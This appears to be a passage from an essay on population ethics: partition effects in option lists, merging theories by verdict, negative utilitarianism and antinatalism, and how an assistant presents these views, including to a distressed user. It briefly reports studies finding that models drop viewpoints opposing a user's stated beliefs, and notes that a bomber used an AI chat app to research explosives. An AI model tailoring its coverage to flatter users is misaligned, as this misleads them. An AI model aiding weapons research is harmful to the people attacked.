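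Psychologists have studied this habit mainly in judgements of probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can be given different probabilities. Spelling out what an event includes, which they call unpacking it, raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternatives lowers it.

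Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors a description of a young woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half the doctors estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The total for everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy should have been the same in both groups, but it was 50% with the short list and 69% with the long one. The average estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. In another of their experiments, medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% would have ordered a head scan. When it also mentioned four other conditions, 32% would have.

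Related work concerns *partition dependence*, the tendency for judgements to depend on how the possibilities are divided. Fox and Clemen suggest in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people start by giving every listed event an equal probability and then adjust too little. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking which day will be hottest suggests seven. In experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, 49% of people gave the probability that comes from an equal split among the larger set of possibilities (1/7 in this example) after the second kind of wording, and 19% did after the first.

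Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of those studies with 603 Americans. The effects on probability judgements mostly replicated but were weaker. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, summarises the results as seven effects smaller than the originals, one consistent with the original size, and two that could have been zero. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for the original effect on choices. In the 2003 study, 23% of participants took a risky bet on a share price under the two-way wording and 11% under the other.

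Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein found a much larger effect of grouping in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*. They showed 299 people menus of six items in two categories, with one category listed item by item and the other on a single line that still named all three items. People chose from a category 36 percentage points more often when its items were listed separately. For example, 85% picked an animal charity when the three animal charities had their own lines, and 53% did when they shared one. Tannenbaum and colleagues think readers infer that many other people choose an item that has its own line. An islander who sees four person-affecting entries and one line for "theories that rank whole populations" might similarly infer that most philosophers hold person-affecting views.

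None of these experiments involved moral theories, and picking a charity is a smaller decision than whether to create people. There is still some reason to expect a strong effect in population ethics, where few users have relevant experience or firm preferences. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports weaker partition dependence among people who have either.

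Most readers probably won't divide their belief exactly evenly. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a mixture of the real support for an event and a starting point that gives every option an equal share. A reader who would give the total view 40% on its merits, and who puts half the weight on equal shares, would give it 45% with the two-view list and 30% with the five-view list. That difference is not enough to change the advice on the island.

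A longer list can also improve a judgement. Some of the doctors may have forgotten appendicitis, and an islander who has never heard of the average view learns something from seeing it. The problem is entries that add no new possibility. Wide and narrow versions of a hard person-affecting view agree about S and L, so listing both makes staying look better supported without giving the islanders a new reason to stay. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, and a list with one total view and four varieties of person-affecting view doesn't do that.

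### Votes, and counting theories

Elections have the same problem with near-identical candidates. Suppose six of the ten islanders want to grow. If the ballot offers two almost identical plans for growth and one for staying, the six may split three and three, and staying wins with four votes.

Under other voting rules, an option benefits from having a near-duplicate. Suppose six voters support growth and four support staying, and they rank one plan for growth and two almost identical plans for staying. Each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. The growth plan gets 12 points from its six supporters. If everyone prefers the same one of the two plans for staying, that plan gets 8 points from its four supporters and 6 from the supporters of growth, who rank it second. It wins by 14 to 12, even though the majority prefers growth.

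When an option list divides one view into several entries, readers who count how many entries favour a given choice give that view too much weight, and readers who look for the single most convincing entry give it too little. For example, suppose a reader gives person-affecting views a combined 60% credence and the total view 40%. If the list has one person-affecting entry, that entry ranks first. If it has four equally plausible ones, each gets 15% and the total view ranks first.

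This difficulty also arises for My Favourite Theory, the rule that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should follow the one they think most probable. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) cite Gustafsson and Torpman's defence of the rule but object that it works only if there is a privileged way of counting theories, which they doubt. They add that the rule could lead someone whose favourite theory has a probability of 10% to choose an option they are 90% sure is much worse.

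A defender of the rule could count two theories as one if they have the same implications for every choice the person will face. That would merge the wide and narrow views for someone who will never have to choose between two possible children. But few people know that much about their future choices.

Greaves and Ord prefer to maximise *expected moral value*, which weights the amount at stake under each theory by the theory's probability, as in the earlier island calculation. Splitting a theory with a probability of 60% into four versions with 15% each doesn't change the result if the same amount is at stake under each version. But if seeing four versions has led the reader to raise the versions' combined probability from 60% to 80%, the result will change, and no rule for combining probabilities can correct that.

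### Merging by verdict

A developer could have the assistant divide the views only as finely as the user's question requires. The assistant would merge views that agree about the case, split those that disagree, and name the parameter the verdict depends on. Wu and Bodhwani recommend similar restraint when dividing people into groups, because false differences between groups in a model's output amplify stereotypes.

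The table below applies the rule to three of the island questions. It leaves out variable-value views, which match either the total or the average view depending on how steep the discount is.

| Question | Merged options | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|
| S or L | *Grow*: total, critical level below 7.5. *Stay*: average, critical level above 7.5, hard and very hard person-affecting. *Either*: soft person-affecting. | How good a new life must be to improve the world, and whether it can justify a loss to existing people |
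| S or M | *Add them*: total, critical level below 12.5. *Don't*: average, critical level above 12.5, very hard person-affecting. *Either*: neutral, hard and soft person-affecting. | Whether some newcomers' happiness can make up for others' misery |
| Child at 40 or a different child at 60 | *Wait*: total, average, critical-level, wide person-affecting. *Either*: narrow person-affecting. | Whether it matters that the children are different people |

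The rule fixes both faults described above. The verdict that adding the two miserable people would be wrong now has its own entry, and dividing a family further no longer gives its verdict more entries. A reader who spreads belief evenly will give each verdict on the first question a third of their belief, however many theories support it. There is no particular reason why a third should be right, but the figure no longer depends on how philosophers have divided their theories.

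The weakness is that views that agree here may disagree on the next question, as the average and person-affecting views did when the forecast for the newcomers improved. If the newcomers would live at 60 instead of 10, a critical-level view with the level at 20 would also switch to growth, by 1,050 to 300, while hard person-affecting views would still forbid it. When the choice is between two children, the average view agrees with the total view. An islander who remembers only favoring staying can't tell which of these verdicts follows from their own view.

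The assistant could also ask whether the islander would still want to stay if the newcomers were going to live better than anyone does now. A user who says yes is probably drawn to a person-affecting view, while one who says no is probably drawn to an average or critical-level view. The assistant should name the views inside each merged option so that users can notice if it has put a view in the wrong group.

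How finely the assistant needs to divide the views depends on what the user will do with the answer. A couple with one decision to make lose little if the assistant merges views that agree about it. A foundation writing a policy for hundreds of grants will face many different cases, so it needs the views kept separate.

### When the stakes are very large

Some philosophical results suggest that many of the divisions stop mattering at large scale. Greaves and Ord argue that when enough people are involved, someone who maximises expected moral value will make certain choices according to the total view or a critical-level view, even if they think those views are unlikely to be true.

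Their simplest case is adding one person whose life is good but below average. Suppose the existing people have an average welfare of 50 and the new person would have 10. On the total view, this adds 10 units, whatever the size of the population. On the average view, it lowers the average by 40/(N + 1), where N is the number of existing people. That is a loss of about 3.6 with ten people and about 0.04 with a thousand. If someone has 10% credence in the total view and 90% in the average view, and treats the units as comparable, the average view prevails with ten people and the total view prevails once N exceeds 35. Multiplying the average view's units by a million would raise that threshold, but the total view would still prevail in a large enough population. This reverses the intuition behind variable-value views, which is that extra people matter less when the population is already large.

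Greaves and Ord also consider a case of extinction risk. They assume that humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion people per century who each live a hundred years. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to cut the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. A million years contains 10,000 generations of this size, so the expected gain is a tenth of a generation's welfare, while the sacrifice is a thousandth. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the net loss on a person-affecting view, and the total view prevails if its probability is more than about 1% of the person-affecting view's. In a similar calculation about settling other planets, the ratio is a hundred million.

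These figures assume that both theories assign the same value to helping someone who already exists. Some other ways of comparing theories give each theory equal influence, and the total view may not dominate under those. Greaves and Ord also leave out theories with incomplete or cyclic rankings, which excludes critical-range views. The method leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion even for people who think the total view unlikely. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take the domination result as a reason to reject the method.

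For a user who accepts the method, dividing person-affecting views finely is mostly wasted effort on questions about extinction, since the answer would be the same with one entry or ten. Critical-level views don't need separate entries either. Greaves and Ord show that spreading probability over several critical levels is equivalent to using their weighted average as a single level. For example, with 40% on the total view (a critical level of 0) and 10% on a critical level of 20, the combined level is 4. But the average has to be right, because if it came out above the welfare of future people, the conclusion would reverse and a large future would count as very bad.

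An assistant shouldn't merge the entries on these grounds unless the user has adopted the method. Someone who wants to act on the view they find most convincing will get opposite advice from the total and person-affecting views.

The argument also depends on which theories the calculation includes. According to Greaves and Ord, a rival theory could avoid domination in the extinction case only if its preference for taking the risk grew without limit as the future population grew. They doubt that any serious theory meets this condition. A view that counts only suffering seems to meet it, because a larger future population would probably suffer more in total. Leaving out a view can do harm even on a question where merging views does not.

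### When most people are in the background

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) prove a related result that does not involve moral uncertainty. It concerns the *background population*, meaning everyone who exists whatever we choose, such as past people, animals if they count, and any distant aliens. When this population is large enough, the average view ranks outcomes the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average welfare.

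Adding a person with welfare w to Z people whose average welfare is c changes the average by (w − c)/(Z + 1), which is positive exactly when w is above c. When Z is huge, adding a second or a thousandth person with welfare w changes the average by almost the same amount as adding the first, so the total change is approximately the sum of the individual changes.

Tarsney and Thomas also give a formula for how large the background population must be for the average view to agree with the critical-level view. Suppose that earlier islanders lived at an average of 5. A critical-level view with c = 5 favours L, by 500 to 450, while the average view with no background population favours S. With 170 earlier islanders, S and L both give an average of 7.5, and with more, the average view favours L too. If the earlier islanders averaged 20, the average view and a critical-level view with c = 20 would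 both favour S, however many of them there were.

Variable-value views converge in the same way, but no general formula gives the size of the background population they require, because such a view can be defined to stay close to the total view up to any population size. For the average view, the required size also depends on the options, so a choice affecting astronomically many future people may require an even larger background. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present human population. They acknowledge that versions of the average view that count only future people are a challenge for their argument.

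Greaves and Ord's result and Tarsney and Thomas's result do not conflict over whether the average view is indifferent to large numbers, because the first compares the average view with other views and the second compares changes within it. If a million people live at level 5, adding a person at level 10 raises the average by about five millionths, which is tiny beside the 5 units that a view with a critical level of 5 would count. But giving one existing person an extra unit raises the average by only about one millionth. On the average view, adding the person is therefore worth about five such gains, just as it is on the critical-level view.

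On questions about the whole of humanity, an assistant could group the average, variable-value and critical-level views as one option, on which a new life improves the world if it is better than some reference level. The assistant should then state where that level comes from, which might be a judgement about what makes a life good enough or the average welfare of everyone else who ever lives. Some people who like the average view will be surprised that it can make the level depend on the lives of ancient animals, and may then prefer to choose a level themselves. For a question about the island alone, with no background population, the views still need separate entries.

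### A short list first, and more on request

These considerations suggest giving the list in two steps. The first step has a few broad options, grouped by the reason behind them. For S and L there might be three:

- Happy lives make the world better in proportion to how good they are, so growing is better.
- New lives make the world better only if they are good enough, either by a fixed standard or compared with everyone else's. Staying is better unless the standard is low.
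- There is no reason to create people just because they would be happy, so the islanders should stay, though some people who think this would permit growth because the newcomers' lives would be good.

In the second step, the assistant divides these options further for users who ask. It gives the critical level at which the verdict changes, explains the difference between hard and soft views, and describes cases where views in the same group reach different verdicts.

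The obvious objection is that few users will ask, because people don't request distinctions they have never heard of. Most will therefore see only the first step. This is more worrying because Tannenbaum and colleagues found that participants chose grouped items less often even when they could read every name in the group.

The assistant can reduce the harm by including in the first step every distinction that changes the verdict on the user's question. That is why the third option above mentions the people who would permit growth. For outcome M, the first step would have to say that some views forbid adding the two miserable newcomers. A user who never asks for more would then miss only differences that matter for other questions. This makes the first step a little longer, and the assistant still has to know which question the user is asking. If an islander asks about growth in general without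 saying how the newcomers would live, the assistant can't tell which distinctions matter, and it should ask how they would live before offering a list.

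## Leaving out negative and antinatalist positions

None of the three options in the short list for S and L gives suffering more weight than happiness or objects to having children as such. The example had already left those positions out by describing each life with a single number, though nobody decided to exclude them.

### Suffering inside a net figure

A welfare level of 10 can describe a quiet life with little in it, good or bad, or a turbulent one with a great deal of both. Suppose each newcomer would have 30 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. Suppose also that each of the original ten has 70 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and would lose 5 units of happiness if the island grew. The net totals are the same as before:

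| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (stay) | 700 | 200 | 500 |
| L (grow) | 1,250 | 600 | 650 |

An islander who sees only the figures 500 and 650 cannot know that growth adds 400 units of suffering. The net totals would be the same if each newcomer had 11 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, but growth would then add only 20 units of suffering.

Net figures are enough for someone who thinks a unit of suffering counts exactly as much as a unit of happiness. If suffering instead counts w times as much, S is worth 700 − 200w and L is worth 1,250 − 600w, so S is better once w exceeds 1.375. With the quieter newcomers, w would have to exceed 8.5. A small extra weight on suffering can therefore reverse the advice, depending on how much happiness and suffering the newcomers have, which the net figures don't show.

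### What the positions claim

*Strict negative utilitarianism* counts only suffering. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) defines an act as right under this theory if and only if it results in a sum of negative well-being at least as small as that of any other available act. If "negative well-being" means the suffering within each life, S is better than L because it contains less suffering (200 against 600), and no amount of happiness for the newcomers could change that. But if it refers only to lives that are bad overall, neither S nor L contains any, and the two are equally good under the theory. An assistant that lists the theory has to specify which meaning of "negative well-being" it is using.

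Weaker negative views also count happiness but give suffering more weight. Surveys by Caviola and colleagues suggest that many ordinary people lean this way. Under these views, the verdict on the island depends on w, the weight given to suffering.

On a threshold view, some suffering is so severe that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, but happiness can outweigh milder suffering. If none of the newcomers would suffer that badly, someone with this view could agree with the total view and favour L. If one of them would be tortured, S would be better no matter how happy the other nineteen were.

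Antinatalism is about creating people, and need not rest on any of these theories of value. The philosopher David Benatar, its best-known defender, proposed in 2024 to define it as the view that it is "morally wrong to bring sentient beings into existence" (quoted in *Introduction*, an article on the varieties of antinatalism). Some antinatalists object that nobody consents to being born, which would apply even to a life without suffering. Conversely, a strict negative utilitarian could approve of a birth that reduced suffering overall, for instance if the child was likely to become a good doctor. People also use "antinatalism" for the milder opinion that there should be fewer births, which *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024) suggests calling "selective pronatalism" instead.

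*Pro-mortalism* is the claim that it is better for people to die than to go on living. Antinatalists commonly reject it, and they can do so consistently because a living person has relationships, plans and future happiness to lose, while someone who never exists misses nothing. An assistant that treats the two positions as one misdescribes antinatalism, and the confusion could be dangerous for some users.

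### Benatar's asymmetry argument

Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a reply to critics of his book *Better Never to Have Been*, restates his main argument in four premises:

1. Pain is bad when someone feels it.
2. Pleasure is good when someone feels it.
3. It is good for pain to be absent, even when no one exists to enjoy its absence.
4. Missing pleasure is bad only if there is a person who is deprived of it.

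The antinatalist argument is based on a comparison between a world in which a person exists and one in which they never do. Never existing spares them pain, which is an advantage. Existing gives them pleasure, but this is no advantage over never existing, because nobody would have been deprived of it. On this argument, coming into existence is therefore always a harm. If a new person would have 30 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, the suffering counts against creating them, but the happiness doesn't count in favour.

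For the twenty newcomers, this gives the same 400 units as strict negative utilitarianism. The original ten's lost happiness matters on Benatar's view, because they exist and are deprived of it, but strict negative utilitarianism gives it no weight.

David Spurrett objects that pain and pleasure are too narrow a basis for comparing existing with never existing. He thinks a human life is valuable in itself, so its absence should count as bad. Benatar answers that pain and pleasure stand for all harms and benefits, so any value a life has is already counted as a benefit.

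Knutsson, who also holds a negative view, disputes the second premise. He denies that any experience is better than neutral, and reports that he mainly felt relief at the high points of his own life. Benatar has little need to answer this, because if pleasure is only relief from something bad, the case for creating people is even weaker. Most readers will think Knutsson is wrong about their own experiences, and he concedes that the dispute may come down to how people choose to label them.

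Thaddeus Metz questions the third premise. He thinks the absence of pain is merely "not bad" when there is nobody to enjoy it. Benatar replies that by "good" he means better than the presence of pain, judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise exist. This makes the third premise easier to accept but the fourth harder to defend. If the interests of someone who might have existed can make absent pain better, it is unclear why they can't also make absent pleasure worse.

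Benatar's answer is that the difference explains four other judgements, which he thinks most people accept:

- We have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's benefit, but not strange to avoid having one because it would suffer.
- We can regret, for a child's sake, having created it to suffer, but we can't regret for a child's sake having failed to create it.
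- We are rightly sad about people suffering far away, but have no reason to mourn the happy people missing from uninhabited islands.

Spurrett doubts that people agree about the first two judgements. Benatar dismisses his examples as the opinions of people "unschooled in these matters", and says that nearly all the philosophers who have written about future people accept the first judgement. That leaves out defenders of the total view, and McMahan has since come to think there is some moral reason to create happy people. The survey evidence also poses a problem for Benatar, since about three quarters of Spears's respondents counted a child's future happiness as a reason to have the child.

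Other critics accept the judgements but explain them differently. Rivka Weinberg, who suspects that Benatar's conclusion is right but has found no good argument for it, points out that only people who exist at some time have interests. Creating a miserable child therefore sets back somebody's interests, but failing to create a happy one does not. Benatar objects that she considers only what happens when someone violates each supposed duty. When someone fulfils it, the pattern reverses, because creating a happy child advances somebody's interests and declining to create a miserable one does not. The objection is fair, but a defender of Weinberg could reply, as Frick might, that whether someone has done wrong depends on whether they have failed anybody.

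A critic can also grant all four premises and deny that the conclusion follows. Metz thinks we need to know how much pleasure and pain a life contains before we can call it a harm. Benatar says the amounts are irrelevant, since existence has a disadvantage and no compensating advantage. That commits him to saying that a life of endless joy with one pinprick harms the person who lives it. He accepts that a life with no pain would be neither a harm nor a benefit, and Campbell Brown argues that this leads to doubtful conclusions about which outcomes are better.

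Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, also accepts the asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better. Yoshizawa (2021), in *A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, raises the related objection that the four supporting judgements concern whole lives, while Benatar applies the asymmetry to the pains and pleasures within a life. This mismatch seems to be the argument's weakest point. The duty not to create a miserable child doesn't obviously support the claim that 20 units of suffering make a life not worth starting even if it also contains 30 units of happiness.

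### The world-ending objection

Strict negative utilitarianism ranks an empty island above S because an empty island contains no suffering, even though the ten islanders in S have good lives. Critics conclude that the theory would make it right to kill everyone painlessly if someone could. The objection would apply even to a paradise with a little mild suffering. Knutsson traces it to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own theory, and to a 1958 English version by R. N. Smart.

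Knutsson's main reply is that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem. It combines the total view with a duty to produce the best outcome, which implies that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly and replace them with beings whose lives would contain more welfare overall. Dale Jamieson described this *replacement argument* in 1984, but philosophers have rarely mentioned it since. Knutsson finds it the more disturbing of the two because killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, is less objectionable than killing to create extra happiness.

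Another reply is that killing everyone would never be the best choice in practice. A failed attempt could cause enormous suffering, and people who want to reduce suffering have strong reasons to cooperate with those who value other things. Knutsson thinks traditional utilitarians can give much the same reply, so it favours neither theory. A utilitarian might add that people do the most good by developing a character that rules out such acts. Knutsson finds this unsatisfactory for both theories, since the act could still be right in principle.

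He concludes only that the objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson agrees that many of the common objections apply to both traditional and negative utilitarianism, so he offers new cases that he thinks count only against the negative view. The Center, which promotes suffering-focused ethics, replies that these cases also have counterparts that count against traditional utilitarianism.

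None of this will reassure someone who thinks that killing people is wrong whatever the consequences. But that person can reject both utilitarian theories and still hold a negative view about which outcomes are better, just as someone can accept the total view without thinking that anyone must have children. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) changes the theory of value instead, basing it on needs rather than pleasure and pain, so that the theory no longer requires an end to all sentient life. Weaker negative views may avoid the problem altogether. In the island example, S is better than an empty island unless suffering counts more than 3.5 times as much as happiness.

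### How the positions drop out

A developer who takes the options from a reference work will usually end up without a negative view, since neither of the two introductions discussed earlier lists one. The formulas in *Population Ethics* all start from average welfare, so the problem with net figures applies to them too. When discussing practical implications, the page mentions that someone might have stronger reason to prevent bad lives than to create good ones, but it treats this as a weaker version of the Asymmetry and doesn't list it separately.

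Scoring the list may then reinforce the gap. Suppose the reference set consists of the five approaches in that introduction. An answer that lists all five has perfect coverage and validity. If the assistant adds a negative view, coverage stays the same and validity falls to 5/6, even though the answer has improved. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a benchmark measures coverage only of the viewpoints its collection process makes visible. A developer who sees a low score may still not learn what is missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) observes that existing studies of this kind of coverage don't discuss which topics models leave out or what follows from leaving them out.

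The wording of a question can exclude a position too. Someone who asks whether to have a child at 40 now or a different child at 60 later leaves out the option of having neither, which an antinatalist would recommend.

The user's opinions can also narrow the list of views an assistant presents. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected about 1,200 Reddit discussions on economics, politics and everyday moral disputes. They split the comments into single claims, grouped the claims into viewpoints, and had a language model judge which viewpoints an answer contained. When the prompt revealed what the user believed, models covered fewer viewpoints and tended to drop those that opposed the user's.

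The measurements are rough. In a check of 100 judgements, Mundada and colleagues found that the judging model agreed with human raters 80% of the time and tended to accept near misses. A reviewer also objected that they measured coverage across several generated answers, although a user normally sees only one. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and in population ethics it could either exclude antinatalism or favour it. An assistant might leave out antinatalism for a user who says they have always wanted a big family, or leave out every other view for a user who says that life is mostly suffering.

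Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether models include negative or antinatalist positions when they list views. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested models on utilitarian dilemmas, but none about creating people. It found that the models tend to reject harming some people to help others, while strongly endorsing impartial concern for everyone.

The closest evidence is a demonstration by the software company Opper, *親は子供に同意なく誕生させる点で子供に対して罪を背負っている?*, whose title asks whether parents wrong their children by bringing them into existence without consent. All six models voted no. Two of them named antinatalism, and one mentioned Benatar's argument, noting that many philosophers criticise it. But the format required the models to take a side, so the result doesn't show which views they would offer to the islanders.

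### Standing, uptake and coherence

Weaker negative views have reasonable support among philosophers. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* quotes Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist describing themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family", and J. W. N. Watkins calling himself "sort of negative utilitarian". The Center has an interest in making the list of sympathisers look long. Arrhenius and Bykvist have also endorsed the world-ending objection, so they presumably don't accept the strict theory. The strict theory has fewer defenders, though an academic journal published Knutsson's defence of it.

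Benatar's argument has been widely discussed, including in a special issue of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, but most of his critics think it fails. Antinatalism is therefore more widely discussed than accepted. Weinberg rejects Benatar's argument, the best-known one for antinatalism, but still thinks its conclusion is probably true.

There is more evidence of support for views that prioritise suffering than for antinatalism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a 2017 survey of 14,866 people in which about a third chose minimising suffering as the most important aim for a future civilisation. In a survey of 99 people, about 45% said that no number of extra happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering. That answer fits a threshold view, but respondents were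 deciding about their own lives, not judging whether one person's happiness can outweigh another's agony. Neither result shows much support for ignoring happiness or measures how many people think having children is wrong.

Strict negative utilitarianism is as coherent as the total view. It gives every outcome a number, so its rankings contain no cycles or gaps. But it breaks one of Arrhenius's conditions, Egalitarian Dominance, because it treats a world where everyone lives at 100 without suffering as no better than one where everyone lives at 1 without suffering. Threshold views have an awkward boundary, since suffering can be outweighed just below the threshold but not just above it. Antinatalism gives clear guidance to anyone deciding whether to have a child, but less clear guidance on ranking whole populations.

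These results support listing a weaker negative view whenever the answer depends on how suffering and happiness compare. There is less reason to list strict negative utilitarianism and antinatalism, but both meet the minimum standard, and having few supporters is poor evidence against a view in such a small field.

### Reasons to leave them out

A developer would find it hard to justify leaving negative views out of an assistant's answer because of their grim implications while including the total view. The total view can recommend creating any amount of torment if enough barely good lives come with it, and the joint statement rejects excluding it on such grounds. Negative views may seem different mainly because critics know their implications in a violent form.

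Concern about self-harm is a better reason. A person who is thinking about suicide may ask an assistant whether it would have been better never to be born, and may hear a balanced survey as partial agreement. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of how to stop models from flattering users, points out that when people say they intend to do something harmful, an assistant that engages without saying whether the act is a good idea can seem to approve of it. The conditional answer withholds judgement, so it is the wrong form for someone in danger, and an assistant should never present dying as one of the options.

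How much this concern matters depends on the user and the conversation. It is no reason to hide negative views from an economist comparing population policies, and it is a much stronger reason to leave out pro-mortalism than to leave out the claim that suffering deserves extra weight.

Antinatalism has also been linked to violence. On May 17, 2025, a man detonated a bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, the explosion killed him, injured numerous people and destroyed the clinic's building. The affidavit in the case attributes the attack to his "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology". Prosecutors charged a second man with helping him, and an FBI official said the two had met in online antinatalist forums (OPB, *Seattle man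 charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, 2025). The second man died in federal custody that June, so the charges remained allegations (Mallin and Sarnoff, *Alleged accomplice in California fertility clinic bombing dies in federal custody*, 2025).

One attack is little evidence of how likely people who hold these views are to be violent, and the official account contains no indication that a neutral description of antinatalism played a part. According to the affidavit, the attacker did use an AI chat application to research explosives. That is a strong reason for assistants to refuse such help to anyone, but it has no bearing on whether they should explain a moral view.

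*Introduction* reports that most antinatalists, including Benatar, also find the idea of ending existing lives abhorrent. It contrasts them with *efilists*, members of an online movement that wants all sentient life to end. It also raises the concern that antinatalism becomes harder to keep non-violent as it extends from humans to all sentient beings. An assistant can respond to this concern by saying plainly that neither a negative view nor antinatalism justifies violence, and by not sending users to forums where people may claim otherwise.

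### Reasons to include them

If the assistant leaves out every view that gives suffering extra weight, the islanders lose a reason for staying that doesn't depend on any person-affecting theory, and they may never ask how much suffering growth would bring. Someone who already gives suffering extra weight may suspect that the assistant is hiding their view. The assistant also favours the remaining views without arguing for them.

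Defenders of inclusion often point out that explaining a view is not recommending it, but offering a view as an option implies that a sensible person might act on it. The assistant can accept that implication for a weaker negative view, and for antinatalism when the question is whether to have a child, since remaining childless harms nobody. It can't do so for pro-mortalism or for any duty to end other people's lives. If a student asks what those positions are, the assistant should still explain them accurately, with the objections, but it should not list them as options for what to do.

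### Four ways to handle a position

An assistant can omit a position silently, say that it has omitted it, mention it briefly or include it in full. Suppose a policy analyst asks what the main moral views imply about S and L. Another user writes that they wish they had never been born, and asks whether philosophers agree that nobody should be. The assistant should respond to the second user's distress before anything else, whichever approach it takes:

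"I'm so sorry it feels this bad. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it, please call your local emergency number or a crisis line now, or go to someone you trust."

The right-hand column shows only what the assistant would say after that.

| Approach | To the policy analyst | To the distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| Silent omission | "On the total view, growth is better. On a standard person-affecting view, the island should stay as it is." | "What has been happening lately?" |
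| Declared omission | "I've left out views that give suffering extra weight and views that oppose having children. I can add them if you'd like." | "Philosophers do discuss that question, but I'd rather not go into it while you're feeling like this. Can we talk about what's been happening?" |
| Brief mention | "Some views give suffering more weight than happiness, which can favour staying. A few philosophers think it is wrong to create anyone." | "No, most don't. A few argue against creating new people, but that doesn't mean your life isn't worth living, or that anyone would be better off without you." |
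| Full inclusion | "Growth would add 550 units of happiness and 400 of suffering. If suffering counts more than about 1.4 times as much, staying is better. Antinatalists would also stay, because they think being created harms a person even if their life is good. Critics reply that enough happiness can make a life worth starting." | "Benatar argues that missing out on pleasure deprives nobody who never exists, while avoiding pain is good, so being born is always a harm. Critics say this ignores how good a life can be. He isn't saying that people who are alive should die." |

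Silently omitting these positions is the worst choice for the analyst, who can't tell from the answer that anything is missing. Stating the omission takes one sentence and lets the analyst ask for more, although many people won't. A brief mention of the positions is enough if the newcomers would suffer very little. If 400 extra units of suffering are at stake, the analyst needs a full account, including the weight on suffering at which the advice changes.

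A brief mention suits the distressed user better, because it answers their question truthfully and separates the philosophical claim from any judgement about their own life. Full inclusion is accurate, but it gives someone in pain an argument that their birth was a harm, followed by a qualification they may not take in. Silent omission would be fine if they had only said they wished they had never been born, since that isn't a request for a survey of philosophy. But this user asked a direct question, and ignoring it could feel like evasion. If even a brief mention seems likely to draw them into arguing the point, declaring the omission is better, and the assistant can return to the question later if the user is safe and still wants to discuss it.
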